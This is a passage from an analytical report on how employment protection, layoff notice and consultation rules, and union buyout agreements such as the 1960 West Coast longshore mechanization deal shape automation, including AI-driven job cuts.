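In Europe, most of the large reforms concerned temporary workers. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, studied manufacturing in 18 countries from 2000 to 2016. Five of the countries (Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Sweden) made it much easier to use fixed-term contracts. They distinguished new products from new production processes, such as automation equipment. Firms introduce new processes to cut labour costs more often than they introduce new products for that reason.

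The overall share of firms that innovated hardly changed after the reforms, but innovating firms became more likely to introduce new products. The share of them that did so rose by 10 percentage points, or 15% of its earlier level, while the share that introduced only new processes fell by 10 points, or 35%. These effects took more than five years to appear. Manera and Uccioli suggest they arose because firms with access to flexible labour have less reason to make their permanent staff more productive.

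This supports the view that strict rules push firms towards labour-saving technology, but only for rules on temporary work. Manera and Uccioli found no significant effect from reforms of the protection for regular employees, though those reforms were smaller, so the study can't rule one out. Process innovation as a whole did not decline, because firms that introduced new products continued to change their processes too. The shift also left workers worse off, since the share of them on temporary contracts rose by 30% to 50%.

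The studies don't support a confident claim that dismissal costs slow automation or that they speed it up. Dismissal costs probably discourage large employers from reorganising around a new technology, but probably also encourage some employers to choose machines over new staff. None of the studies isolates the decision whether to dismiss a particular worker because a machine can do her job, which is the decision that matters most here.

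### The dispute over Europe's lag in high technology

Claims in the policy debate have been more confident than those in the research. The OECD's economic outlook *Resilient growth but with increasing fragilities* (2025) describes strict employment protection law as "a potential key reason" why continental Europe trails the United States in high technology. Coatanlem and Coste go further and call investment in technology and biotechnology "essentially unprofitable" in the EU, because projects fail so often and restructuring costs so much. They found that businesses spent much less on research in these fields in countries with higher restructuring costs, with spending ranging from 0.1% of national income in Italy to 3% in Switzerland.

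The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, replied in May 2026 with *Employment Protection Works*. TUAC attributes the gap to Europe's fragmented capital markets, its shortage of venture capital and the scale of American public research, and cites earlier OECD work that reached the same conclusion. It also argues that countries with very different levels of job protection often have similarly low AI investment.

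TUAC is right that the OECD's claim is hard to separate from these other explanations. *Why Europe lags behind in high-tech sectors*, a policy brief based on research at the European Central Bank, agrees with the OECD about flexible labour markets but also credits better governance and lighter administration. Countries tend to have several of these advantages at once. Switzerland, for example, has low restructuring costs, large drug companies and a great deal of capital.

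But TUAC's reply doesn't show that dismissal costs have no effect. A shortage of venture capital and a high cost of failure could both hold investment back. Two countries with different dismissal laws can also have equally low investment for different reasons.

The dispute is also mostly about developing technology rather than using it to replace staff. A company that hires 500 engineers for a risky project worries about having to dismiss them if it fails, but an insurer that buys an AI agent from an American supplier doesn't take that risk. Europe could therefore fall behind in building AI because of its dismissal laws and still adopt it quickly in its offices.

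Coatanlem and Coste would weaken dismissal protection only for high earners, arguing that this would make risky projects affordable while leaving most people's protection in place. But high earners include software developers and analysts, whose work AI agents can increasingly do. Canton prefers the Danish system, known as flexicurity, which combines easier dismissal with generous unemployment support and help finding work. It protects the person instead of the job, and taxpayers bear part of the cost of change.

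### Who gains when protection weakens

A reform in Italy shows how employers and workers can share the benefits of weaker dismissal protection. Before 2015, workers unfairly dismissed by larger firms could often get their jobs back. The reform, part of the Jobs Act, instead gave new recruits at firms with more than 15 employees compensation that rose with length of service. Smaller firms kept their existing rules. *Job protection deregulation, productivity and the distribution of income in Italy*, an OECD working paper by Ciminelli and Franco, compared firms above and below the threshold.

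The reform raised total factor productivity in the larger firms by 1% on average in each of the next five years, relative to the smaller ones. Output per worker rose slightly more, partly because firms invested more capital per worker. This increase in capital accompanied weaker protection, whereas the increase in the United States had accompanied stronger protection, which is another reason to doubt that dismissal costs affect investment in the same direction everywhere.

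Most of the benefit went to the owners. Ciminelli and Franco found that the labour share, the part of a firm's value added that goes to workers, had fallen by 0.7 percentage points after five years. For example, if output per worker is 1.2% higher and the labour share falls from 60% to 59.3%, average pay is almost exactly what it would have been without the reform, and the owners keep nearly all of the gain.

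TUAC cites this study as evidence that deregulation benefits employers, which is a fair reading of how the gains were divided. But productivity did rise, which gives some support to the OECD's side. We can't tell from the study how much of the rise came from new technology, since easier dismissal can also raise productivity by helping firms match people to jobs.

Workers who would otherwise have had no job may gain in a way that the labour share does not measure. TUAC argues that strict dismissal law reduces hiring and dismissals by similar amounts and so leaves total employment roughly unchanged. But a newer study of 164,048 yearly firm records, summarised in the University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026), found that strict law lowers the number of people a firm employs, though it also keeps employment steadier when the firm's output changes.

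### When slower automation can be better

Even if dismissal costs slow automation, that is not necessarily a loss. Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2025) argue that employers can automate too fast even when judged only on efficiency, leaving aside who gets the money. Their argument holds only if displaced workers take a long time to move into new work and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime.

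Under these conditions, automation takes income from workers when they need it most and produces much of its benefit later. An employer weighs present costs against future savings using the market interest rate. A displaced worker who can't borrow would give up a larger future gain for some income now, but the employer has no reason to take that into account. A government can therefore help by slowing automation while workers move to new jobs. This reason for slowing it would disappear if workers could borrow freely or found comparable jobs at once.

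Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, argues that training courses and job counsellors can handle only so many people at a time, so when many workers are displaced at once, some have to wait for help, and some of those give up on work altogether. His model compares two paths to the same final level of AI use. The share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good is 8% when the main phase of adoption takes 14.6 years and 26% when it takes 4.4 years.

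In this model, the faster path is worthwhile only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by 12% if we count only market output and assign no value to the free time of people who stop working. So-so automation would raise productivity by less than that, while a very productive AI could easily raise it by more. But the calculation gives no extra weight to the losses of displaced workers, who may be much worse off even when the total is positive.

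Levy Yeyati also estimates the loss that one more displaced worker imposes on the others in the queue. At the peak of the slower transition, this loss is equivalent to 1.29 years of average earnings, discounted to the start of the transition. That is about twice the US restructuring cost of 7 months' pay and about half the Dutch one. On this rough comparison, American employers pay less than the harm they cause, and Dutch employers pay more. Five years after the peak, the estimate falls to 0.46 years, so a charge designed to prevent crowding would be temporary, whereas dismissal law applies all the time.

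A month's pay in severance discourages an employer from dismissing a worker as much as a month's pay in legal fees, but only severance gives the worker something to live on while she retrains. Beraja and Zorzi argue that fast automation is harmful because displaced workers have trouble borrowing, and severance reduces their need to borrow.

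## Notice, disclosure and the duty to consult

Advance notice, unlike severance, lets a worker look for another job while she still earns a wage. Many countries require notice when an employer cuts a large number of jobs at once, and some also make the employer discuss the cuts with workers' representatives.

The employer first counts the planned job losses to see whether the rules apply. It then gives details of the cuts to the workers or their representatives, and usually to a public authority. If the law requires consultation, the employer must discuss how to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects. It can dismiss the workers once a fixed period has passed, even if everyone it consulted objected.

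### The American and European procedures

The main US law is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. It requires 60 days' notice to the workers or their union and to state and local government, but no discussion. Some states have stricter versions. New York requires 90 days' notice and covers smaller layoffs (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

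The EU's directive on collective redundancies requires an employer contemplating mass dismissals to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement". The employer must give them its reasons, the number and types of jobs affected, and the criteria for choosing whom to dismiss. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that an employer may not send dismissal notices until this consultation is over.

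| | US WARN Act | California | New York | EU directive (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | 100 or more employees | Sites with 75 or more | 50 or more full-time employees in the state | Depends on the size of the site and the number of dismissals |
| Layoffs covered | 50 at one site if that is a third of the staff, or 500 | 50 within 30 days | 25 at one site if that is a third of the staff, or 250 | 10 to 30 or more within 30 days, depending on the size of the site, or 20 within 90 days |
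| Minimum wait | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | 30 days after notifying the authority |
| Must the employer consult? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cost of breaking the rule | Up to 60 days' pay and benefits per worker, plus a possible fine | Similar | Similar | Each country decides |

All of these rules depend on the number of dismissals, so they would not have helped the accounts clerk in Gran Canaria, whose employer dismissed only her. An employer that brings in AI agents team by team could also stay below the thresholds. An insurer that dismissed 45 clerks a month would never reach California's threshold of 50. The federal act partly prevents this by adding together smaller layoffs within 90 days unless the employer shows they had separate causes.

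An American employer that gives no notice owes each worker roughly what it would have paid her during the notice period, so it can choose to pay the penalty and dismiss people immediately. The worker in the earlier example earned 60,000 a year, and replacing her with an AI agent would save 48,000 a year. Her pay for 60 days is about 10,000, which adds about two and a half months to the payback period.

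Enforcement is also weak, because the US Department of Labor does not enforce the act and workers have to sue. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that employers gave notice of only about a third of the closures and mass layoffs the act appeared to cover.

In Europe the penalty for failing to consult varies by country. Spanish courts can declare a mass dismissal void, which gives the workers their jobs back. British law, which kept the EU's rules after Brexit, provides only compensation. In 2022 the ferry company P&O dismissed nearly 800 seafarers without consulting anyone and replaced them with cheaper agency crews. Its chief executive told Parliament that the company had knowingly broken the law because no union would have accepted the plan. P&O included pay for the missing consultation in its settlement offers. Britain has since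 legislated to raise the maximum award from 90 to 180 days' pay.

### What employers report about AI

Since March 2025, New York's layoff form has included a checkbox for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. An employer that ticks the box must also name the technology. By February 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and none had ticked it, according to the state data in HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026).

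The National Law Review suggests that either AI is not contributing to mass layoffs in New York or employers are not reporting it. Underreporting is probably at least part of the answer. Employers nationwide attributed just under 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, according to the Challenger count. At that rate, about eight of the 160 companies that filed in New York would have ticked the box. The comparison is rough, since Challenger counts jobs rather than companies, but zero is still surprisingly low.

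Even employers that cite AI to impress investors have little reason to tick a box on a state form saying that it contributed to layoffs. An honest employer also might not know whether it did. If 100 clerks become 25% more productive with AI just as sales fall, the company could attribute the 20 job cuts to either.

The instructions also leave room for doubt. Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory, but the employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb, interviewed in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), wants clearer guidance on what counts and whether employers have to answer. He doubts the checkbox will achieve much until then.

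Connecticut followed with Public Act 26-15, which the governor signed in June 2026. Employers that file a WARN notice there must now address whether the job losses are connected to AI or other technological change. The law took effect only in October, so it is too early to compare its results with New York's.

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, have proposed a national version, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. Companies and federal agencies would report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would compile them into a public report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, but Congress has not passed it.

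New York's legislature has also passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which was still awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), employers would have to report the workers they displaced, the hours they cut, the jobs they created and the posts they chose not to refill because of AI. The figure for unfilled posts could be the most useful, since layoff notices don't include it. But employers would still decide what to attribute to AI.

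### How California weakened its bill

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, was originally much stronger. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show what the legislature removed.

The first version required 90 days' notice when technology displaced at least 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. It also covered contractors whose contracts the employer ended. At employers with more than 100 workers, those affected would have had first claim on other positions, and the employer could not have discharged them during the notice period. Employers would also have had to notify the state when they reduced or stopped hiring because of AI.

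Legislators first cut the notice period to 60 days. They later dropped the separate notice requirement, the claim on other positions and the protection during the notice period. They kept the duty to report a halt in hiring until near the end, then replaced it with a study. The state's employment department must report by January 2028 on how AI affects hiring, and may recommend a notice requirement.

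The final law adds information to notices that California already required. If AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must label the notice as a technology displacement. It must also state the number, occupation and location of the jobs, the tasks it will automate and the type of system it will use. The state will publish a summary every quarter.

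California's requirement to describe the automated tasks is more informative than New York's checkbox. An employer cannot easily give a vague answer, and a displaced claims clerk could learn which of her skills are losing value. But the employer still decides whether AI was a substantial cause. The law leaves the existing thresholds, notice period and penalties unchanged, as Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) points out. The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

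SB 951 will probably apply from January 2027, because its text sets no start date and California laws generally take effect on the following January 1. Giella gives July 2027, but appears to have confused SB 951 with SB 947, another law that Newsom signed the same day. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives July 1, 2027 only for SB 947.

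### AI that chooses whom to dismiss

SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must check the decision against other relevant information, and the employer must tell the worker that it used the system. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

SB 947 gives workers some protection from arbitrary or mistaken dismissals, but not from automation. If an insurer used software to rank its claims clerks and automatically dismissed the ten with the lowest scores, it would violate the law, even if it then hired ten new clerks. But the law would not stop a manager from deciding herself to give all the clerks' work to an AI agent.

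SB 947 leaves enforcement to the state labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors, and does not let workers sue under it, according to the California Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

### Canada's right to reopen a contract

Canadian unions generally may not strike while a contract is in force. If an employer signs a three-year contract and brings in a new machine six months later, the union could have to wait two and a half years before it can strike. A technology reopener gives the union a right to reopen bargaining during the contract.

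Canada's reopener began with a railway dispute. Diesel locomotives could travel further than steam engines without servicing, so in 1964 Canadian National planned "run-throughs", in which trains would no longer change crews at Nakina in Ontario and Wainwright in Alberta. Crews would have to work longer trips or move to another town, and both towns stood to lose much of their income. The contract did not forbid the change, so the company saw no need to negotiate. About 2,800 workers called in sick in protest, and the government appointed a judge, Samuel Freedman, to investigate.

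Freedman reported in 1965 that the company had acted within its rights, but he thought the law gave employers too much freedom. He believed an employer that introduces new technology has a responsibility to see that its workers do not suffer as a result. He recommended letting an arbitrator decide whether a proposed change would materially affect working conditions. If it would, the company would have to negotiate and could not impose the change while the contract lasted.

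Parliament adopted a weaker version in the early 1970s, and several provinces passed similar laws. Under the federal labour code, an employer must give the union 120 days' notice of a technological change that is likely to affect the conditions or job security of a significant number of employees. The union then has 30 days to ask the federal labour board for permission to reopen bargaining. If the board agrees, the employer may not introduce the technology until the two sides reach an agreement or meet the legal requirements for a strike or lockout.

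If the employer gives no notice, the board can halt the change for up to 120 days and order the employer to reinstate displaced workers and reimburse their lost pay. These powers make the reopener stronger than the WARN Act, which delays only dismissals. An American employer can switch on an AI agent on the day it gives notice, and many send workers home on full pay for the 60-day notice period.

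Yet unions have rarely used the federal reopener, partly because employers can avoid it. It does not apply if the employer announced the change before signing the contract, or if the contract has its own procedure for settling disputes about technology. The parties can also agree to waive the statutory rules if the contract provides some help for affected workers. A union may accept a waiver in exchange for retraining or severance that it values more than an uncertain right to strike.

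The reopener also lets the union bargain only over how to help workers adjust, not over whether the employer may use the technology. The union must show that a significant number of employees are at risk, which is difficult when software removes a few jobs at a time. The code defines technological change as introducing different "equipment or material" and making a related change in how the employer operates. An employer could argue that a new feature in software it already uses does not count.

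The federal code also covers only industries such as railways, airlines, telecommunications and banking, which employ about 6% of Canadian workers. Bank clerks, whose work AI agents could take over, mostly have no union and so no contract to reopen.

Still, the law has probably had more influence than the small number of cases suggests. An employer that wants to avoid mid-contract bargaining has a reason to offer the union something in return for waiving it. Canadian railway contracts, for example, came to include "material change" rules that require the company to give notice and negotiate measures to reduce the harm to workers. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitrator decides on the measures but cannot forbid the change. Railways later used run-throughs widely.

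### Commonwealth Bank's reversal

Australian employers also have to consult about major changes at work, including new technology. Under the standard terms in industry-wide awards, which set minimum conditions, the duty begins only after the employer has made a "definite decision". This is later than in the EU, where the employer must consult while it is still considering dismissals. An Australian employer that fails to consult loses its main defence against an unfair dismissal claim, because the law no longer treats the job loss as a genuine redundancy.

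In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national labour tribunal.

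The bank reversed the cuts in August. It admitted that it had not adequately considered all the relevant factors, apologised, and offered to let the workers keep their jobs, move to another role or leave.

Like the Spanish employers, Commonwealth Bank had overestimated how much work its technology had taken over. But the union challenged the bank's claim within weeks, using what its members knew about the phone queues, and the workers could keep their jobs. The clerk in Gran Canaria had to go to court alone, after losing her job.

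The case is weak evidence that consultation can save jobs when the technology works. The bank reversed its decision because it still needed the workers, and it did not promise to stop using the bot. If calls had fallen enough to make the workers redundant, the union would have had no comparable argument. The reversal also attracted attention partly because it was unusual, and a single success does not show how often consultation changes an employer's decision.

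### What notice achieves

It is hard to find a case in which notice or consultation alone kept a technology out permanently. Authorities that can veto dismissals have more power, but EU law limits how they can use it. Greece's labour ministry could once block mass dismissals. After it refused to let a cement company close a plant, the Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that EU law allowed such a veto in principle, but that Greece's criteria were too vague and restricted companies' freedom to do business.

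How much a notice period delays a change depends on how long the technology takes to install. AT&T spent years preparing each telephone exchange for dial service, so even a 120-day notice period would have caused no delay if the company had planned ahead. An employer that could introduce an AI agent in a month would have to wait about three months longer under a rule like Canada's. That delay could prevent a rushed mistake like Commonwealth Bank's, but it is too short for most people to train for a new occupation.

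Notice seems to help people find work. Studies of Americans displaced in the 1980s generally found that written notice made workers more likely to move straight into a new job, though it was less help to those who still became unemployed. Most employers who gave notice did so by choice, and they may have differed from other employers in ways that also helped their workers.

*Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson, Nekoei and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing Swedish workers just above and just below 55, the age at which many become entitled to longer notice. The two groups should otherwise be similar. Those entitled to longer notice spent less time without work and found better-paid jobs.

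The gains from notice would probably be smaller if many insurers replaced their claims clerks in the same year, because the clerks would be competing for the same vacancies. Sweden gives displaced workers unusually good help with finding a job, so notice could achieve less in a country that offers little such help.

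## Agreements that accept machines in return for pay and job guarantees

A union that controls how work is done can resist a new machine or negotiate terms for accepting it. If its contract requires eight workers for a job that four can do with a forklift, the employer saves little by buying the forklift until the union gives up the rule. In the usual bargain, the union lets the employer introduce machines freely in return for payments into a fund and a guarantee of jobs or income for existing workers. The job guarantee is often an attrition guarantee, under which jobs disappear only as the people who hold them retire or leave.

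The best-known bargain of this kind dates from October 1960. The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), which represented dockers on the US West Coast, made it with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the shipping lines and the companies that loaded their ships.

### What the West Coast dockers sold

Dockers, or longshoremen, then moved most cargo piece by piece, in sacks, crates and barrels. Since the strikes of the 1930s they had won rules that made the work lighter and spread it among more men. For many goods, a sling load, the bundle a winch lifts aboard, could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Each hatch usually had eight men for the work in the hold, and often four rested while the other four worked. If goods arrived on a pallet, dockers had to take them off, set them down on the pier and put them on another pallet before loading them.

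The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) removed most of these rules. Cargo could go straight from truck to ship. The minimum crew in the hold fell to four men, with two more for unloading by hand or four more for loading by hand. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied until an arbitrator decided. Under Canada's later technology reopener, by contrast, the employer has to wait before introducing the machine.

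The union kept the right to object to unsafe or "onerous" work. The 2,100-pound limit still applied to loads that men built by hand under the old conditions. But an employer could easily avoid the limit by adding men or a machine.

*An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979) explains why the union's leaders informally decided in 1957 to let employers buy out the work rules, which the leaders regarded as the dockers' property. They saw trucks and railways taking coastal cargo because dock labour was so expensive. They expected the work to change whatever they did, and they feared that the government would impose worse terms if they resisted.

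### What the employers paid, and to whom

The employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million from an interim deal in 1959, the fund came to $29 million. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes how the parties divided the fund.

At least $11 million was for an income guarantee. If new machines or methods cut the average working time in a port below 140 hours in four weeks (35 hours a week), the fund would make up the difference at $2.857 an hour. The guarantee did not apply if a slump in trade reduced work. To qualify, a docker had to work at least 93% of his group's average hours.

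Most of the rest was for retirement. A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 at 65, or take it in monthly instalments from 62. At the 1960 basic rate of $2.82 an hour, that was about 80 weeks' pay at 35 hours a week. The fund also paid death and disability benefits, and the agreement ruled out layoffs caused by automation.

The employers had limited their risk. If the fund ran short, benefits would shrink in proportion. The employers could also withhold up to $13,650, roughly a full day's contribution, for each day of an unauthorised strike, so the union had to keep its members at work to protect their pensions.

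Only "present fully registered" men, those who already had full status and were known as A-men, could claim from the fund. The union and employers had created a lower status, that of B-men, at about the same time as the agreement. Weir (1967), a former B-man who fiercely attacks the deal in *B Men and Automation*, describes how B-men took the heavy and dirty jobs that A-men left. B-men paid union dues but could not vote. Casual workers, hired by the day, took the remaining jobs. B-men and casual workers handled cargo that paid for the fund but could not draw on it, and neither could men who became A-men after 1960.

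In 1963 the union and employers expelled 82 B-men from the docks. Weir says that over 80% of them were Black and that the hearings were secret. According to the historian Sunny Lim, the men lost their jobs without just cause and fought both the union and the employers in court for 17 years.

More than a third of voters rejected the 1960 agreement, according to Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. Eric Hoffer, a docker and well-known writer, opposed it, arguing that one generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited from another. The attrition guarantee illustrated his point, since the men who voted kept their places and later applicants found fewer.

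### Five ways to fill a fund

The agreement let the employers decide how to collect the $29 million among themselves. Their choice mattered because a levy can encourage or discourage the use of machines. Suppose a terminal has to move 1,000 tons, which takes 1,000 hours by hand or 250 with machines and containers. At $4 an hour, the machines save $3,000 in wages.

| Employer's payment | If it works by hand | If it uses machines | Effect on the choice |
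|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed sum of $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | None |
| $1 per ton of any cargo | $1,000 | $1,000 | None, but all cargo costs more to move |
| $1 per hour of labour | $1,000 | $250 | Favours machines by $750 |
| $1 per ton in containers | $0 | $1,000 | Favours hand work by $1,000 |
| A third of the wages saved | $0 | $1,000 | Favours hand work by $1,000 |

The methods also differ in how much they raise over time. A levy on hours worked brings in less as machines replace people, just when more people need help, whereas a levy on containers brings in more as containers spread. A fixed sum is easy to budget for, but workers get nothing extra if the machines save more than expected.

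Sharing the savings, which sounds like the fairest approach, can block worthwhile investments unless the parties first subtract the cost of the machine. If the machines in the example cost $2,500 to run, the employer gains only $500 and would lose money by paying out $1,000. The savings can also be hard to measure. The West Coast employers kept elaborate productivity records from 1960 to 1963 and then gave up, Keesling reports, because they could not separate the effects of new methods from those of changes in the cargo.

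The employers chose to collect the money mainly by the ton, at about 27 cents for general cargo. A minority on their committee had wanted a formula that also counted hours of labour. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Volkswagenwerk Aktiengesellschaft v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1968) shows how even a levy per ton can favour some companies. The employers measured cars by volume, so an average Volkswagen that weighed 0.9 tons counted as 8.7 tons, and the charge was $2.35 instead of the 25 cents it would have been by weight. This added 22.5% to the cost of unloading the car, compared with an average of 2.2% for other general cargo.

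Volkswagen had little to gain from the agreement, because dockers already unloaded cars with very little handling. It also chartered its own ships, while only shipping lines sat on the committee that designed the levy. The Court ruled that the employers should have submitted the levy to the federal shipping regulator for approval. An appeals court later heard a dispute over who should pay for dockers' benefits, *Transamerican Trailer Transport Inc v. Federal Maritime Commission*, and accepted that any division of the cost among employers with different productivity would be a compromise.

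### Who got the gains

The main study of the agreement is Paul Hartman's *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969). Hartman estimated, in figures that Keesling cites, that dock productivity was about 20% above its 1960 level by 1963 and about 32% above by 1964. The main cause was the end of the restrictive rules. For the first few years, employers gained more from smaller crews and fewer pointless steps than from new machines.

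The union complained that employers were increasing the workload without mechanising, and in 1963 it demanded more forklifts and other machinery, according to Air Freight News. Dockers called the heavier slings "Bridges loads", after the union's president, Harry Bridges. Weir reports that accidents rose 20% in the first year of the agreement while they fell slightly on the East Coast. One year's figures from a critic are weak evidence, but heavier loads and smaller crews could plausibly have caused the rise.

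The employers seem to have kept most of the gain, though estimates of its size differ. Keesling cites a net gain to employers of $120 million, while Carlsson puts the industry's savings at about $200 million without giving a source. If Keesling's figure is what remained after the employers had paid for the fund, the fund equalled about a fifth of the savings. On Carlsson's figure, it equalled about a seventh. Basic pay also rose by 20% between June 1960 and June 1965, but dockers would probably have won some of that without the agreement.

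The union accepted a fixed sum, so nearly all of any unexpected savings would go to the employers. This was not necessarily bad bargaining, because nobody knew in 1960 how much containers would save, and the union might have had less to bargain with if it had waited for better evidence.

The income guarantee never paid out. Average hours stayed above 35 a week throughout the agreement, partly because the Vietnam War filled the ports with military cargo. In 1966 the parties shared out the unused money, and 8,726 A-men received $1,223 each. We can't tell from these years whether the guarantee would have protected the men's income if work had collapsed.

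### The guarantee goes just before the containers come

In July 1966 the union renewed the agreement for five years. The employers now paid $6.9 million a year, and the retirement sum rose to $13,000. A man who had put off retiring under the first agreement gained $5,080 by waiting. To stop others from waiting, the new agreement deducted $83.33 for each month a man stayed after qualifying, up to $3,000. Wages rose by 90 cents an hour over the five years.

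In return, the union gave up the income guarantee, which had cost the employers nothing extra and must have looked unnecessary after years of full employment. Weir reports that 42% of the A-men who voted opposed the renewal, and that it lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle.

Dockers worked 26.7 million hours in 1966 and 19.7 million in 1970, a fall of about a quarter, while the tonnage they handled rose by about a quarter. By 1977 they worked 12 million hours and moved 5.6 times as much cargo per hour as in 1960. Part of this increase came from work moving off the docks. Inland warehouse workers, often members of the Teamsters union, now packed many of the containers, and Keesling's figures don't include their hours.

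In July 1971 the dockers began a strike that became the longest dock strike in US history up to that time. It closed the ports for 134 days, with a break of about three months after a court ordered the men back. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* lists the loss of work and who should pack containers as the main issues. The dockers also objected to "steady men", skilled crane drivers who worked for one company and so no longer took their turn in the union's hiring hall.

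The settlement of February 1972 restored a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for A-men and 18 for B-men, but limited what the employers would pay for it to $5.2 million a year. At about $5 an hour, that would support some 550 A-men with no work at all for a year, out of around 15,000 dockers, so a sharp fall in work would have exhausted the money quickly.

The settlement also introduced a tax of $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed within 50 miles of a port. Companies that used Teamsters to pack containers complained, and a federal judge struck down the tax in May 1972.

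Under the next contract, in 1973, the registered workforce could shrink only by attrition unless both sides agreed otherwise. By then about 13,000 dockers remained, down from 17,000 in 1962.

### Robots in exchange for repair work

In 2002, after a ten-day shutdown of the ports, the ILWU agreed to let scanners and satellite tracking replace clipboards. Its 2008 contract let employers run terminals with robotic cranes and vehicles, and both sides recognised that such terminals would replace some dockers. In return, the union gained the right to maintain and repair the new equipment. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) quotes the industry's arbitrator, who called this exchange "a huge gain for the Union".

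The employers wrote that letter because the union's Los Angeles branch was trying to stop a company from automating its terminal. The contract gave the company the right to automate, so the branch could not easily use it and instead appealed against a planning permit from the port. The local members who stood to lose driving jobs evidently did not think the repair work was enough.

The effect of automation on work at the first two automated terminals is disputed. Nacht and Henry (2022), in a study that the employers commissioned, found that paid hours there rose 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% at the other terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach. The automated terminals more than doubled the number of containers they handled, so each container took at least a third less labour.

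In gCaptain's *West Coast Port Employers Laud Automation Ahead of Labor Talks*, a union official called the report "self-serving" and argued that the automated terminals had simply taken work from the others. Hours also grew at the other terminals, so they didn't lose work outright, but their hours might have grown faster without automated competitors. 2021 was also an exceptional year, when pandemic shopping filled every terminal. The report shows that automation can coincide with more work when trade booms, but it doesn't show what would happen in a slump.

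Average annual pay for dockers who kept their places rose by 59% between 2002 and 2018, from $107,781 to $171,110, by the employers' figures. Consumer prices rose by about 40% over the same period. The contract still has a weekly pay guarantee for registered workers who can't find full-time work, including those affected by technology, according to a 2025 fact sheet from the Pacific Maritime Association. The guarantee doesn't cover casual workers, because they are not registered.

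### Did the East Coast dockers delay the container?

On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) fought containers before accepting them in return for money. In the mid-1960s, New York employers agreed to guarantee dockers 1,600 hours' pay a year in return for smaller crews. They later raised this to 2,080 hours, a full working year. The historian Marc Levinson (2012) writes in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* that in 2005 a tax on containers still funded payments to New York dockers whom the technology had supposedly displaced.

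The New York dockers' guarantee was worth more than the one on the West Coast. They could collect for decades because the tax brought in more money as containers spread. The West Coast union had settled early for a fixed sum and had to strike to get its guarantee back.

The ILA delayed the use of containers somewhat. In 1958 its New York dockers began refusing containers from shipping lines that had not used them before, and the dispute took about a year to resolve. But the first American container ship had sailed from Newark, in ILA territory, in 1956, and the New Jersey side of the harbour soon became one of the world's main container ports.

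The savings were too large for a tax to stop the switch to containers. The ship's owner calculated that loading cost about 16 cents a ton on the first voyage, compared with $5.83 for loose cargo. A tax of $1 a ton would have taken less than a fifth of the difference. These figures leave out the cost of the containers, ships and cranes, but even a much smaller saving would have exceeded the tax.

Resistance did not save many jobs either. *Is the ILA wrong about automation?*, an article in the transport trade journal AJOT, reports that the number of registered dockers on the East and Gulf coasts fell by 35% between 1960 and 1970, from 27,998 to 18,197. On the West Coast it fell by only 10%, from 16,002 to 14,381. AJOT credits the West Coast union's cooperation for the smaller fall. But war cargo and growing trade with Asia also kept the western ports busy, so these totals are weak evidence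 that cooperation saved jobs.

The ILA therefore seems to have done more to raise the cost of using containers than to delay them. Part of that cost came from less efficient work. The political scientist Robert Kagan found that American dockers captured a larger share of the gains from mechanisation than Dutch dockers did. Container terminals in Rotterdam were also cheaper and more efficient than American ones, largely because American unions restricted how employers could work. He thought geography might explain the difference between the two countries better than labour law. Shipping companies can often choose between Rotterdam and Antwerp, but employers on the US West Coast faced the same union in every major port.

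### Coal: money for the fund, no guarantee for the miners

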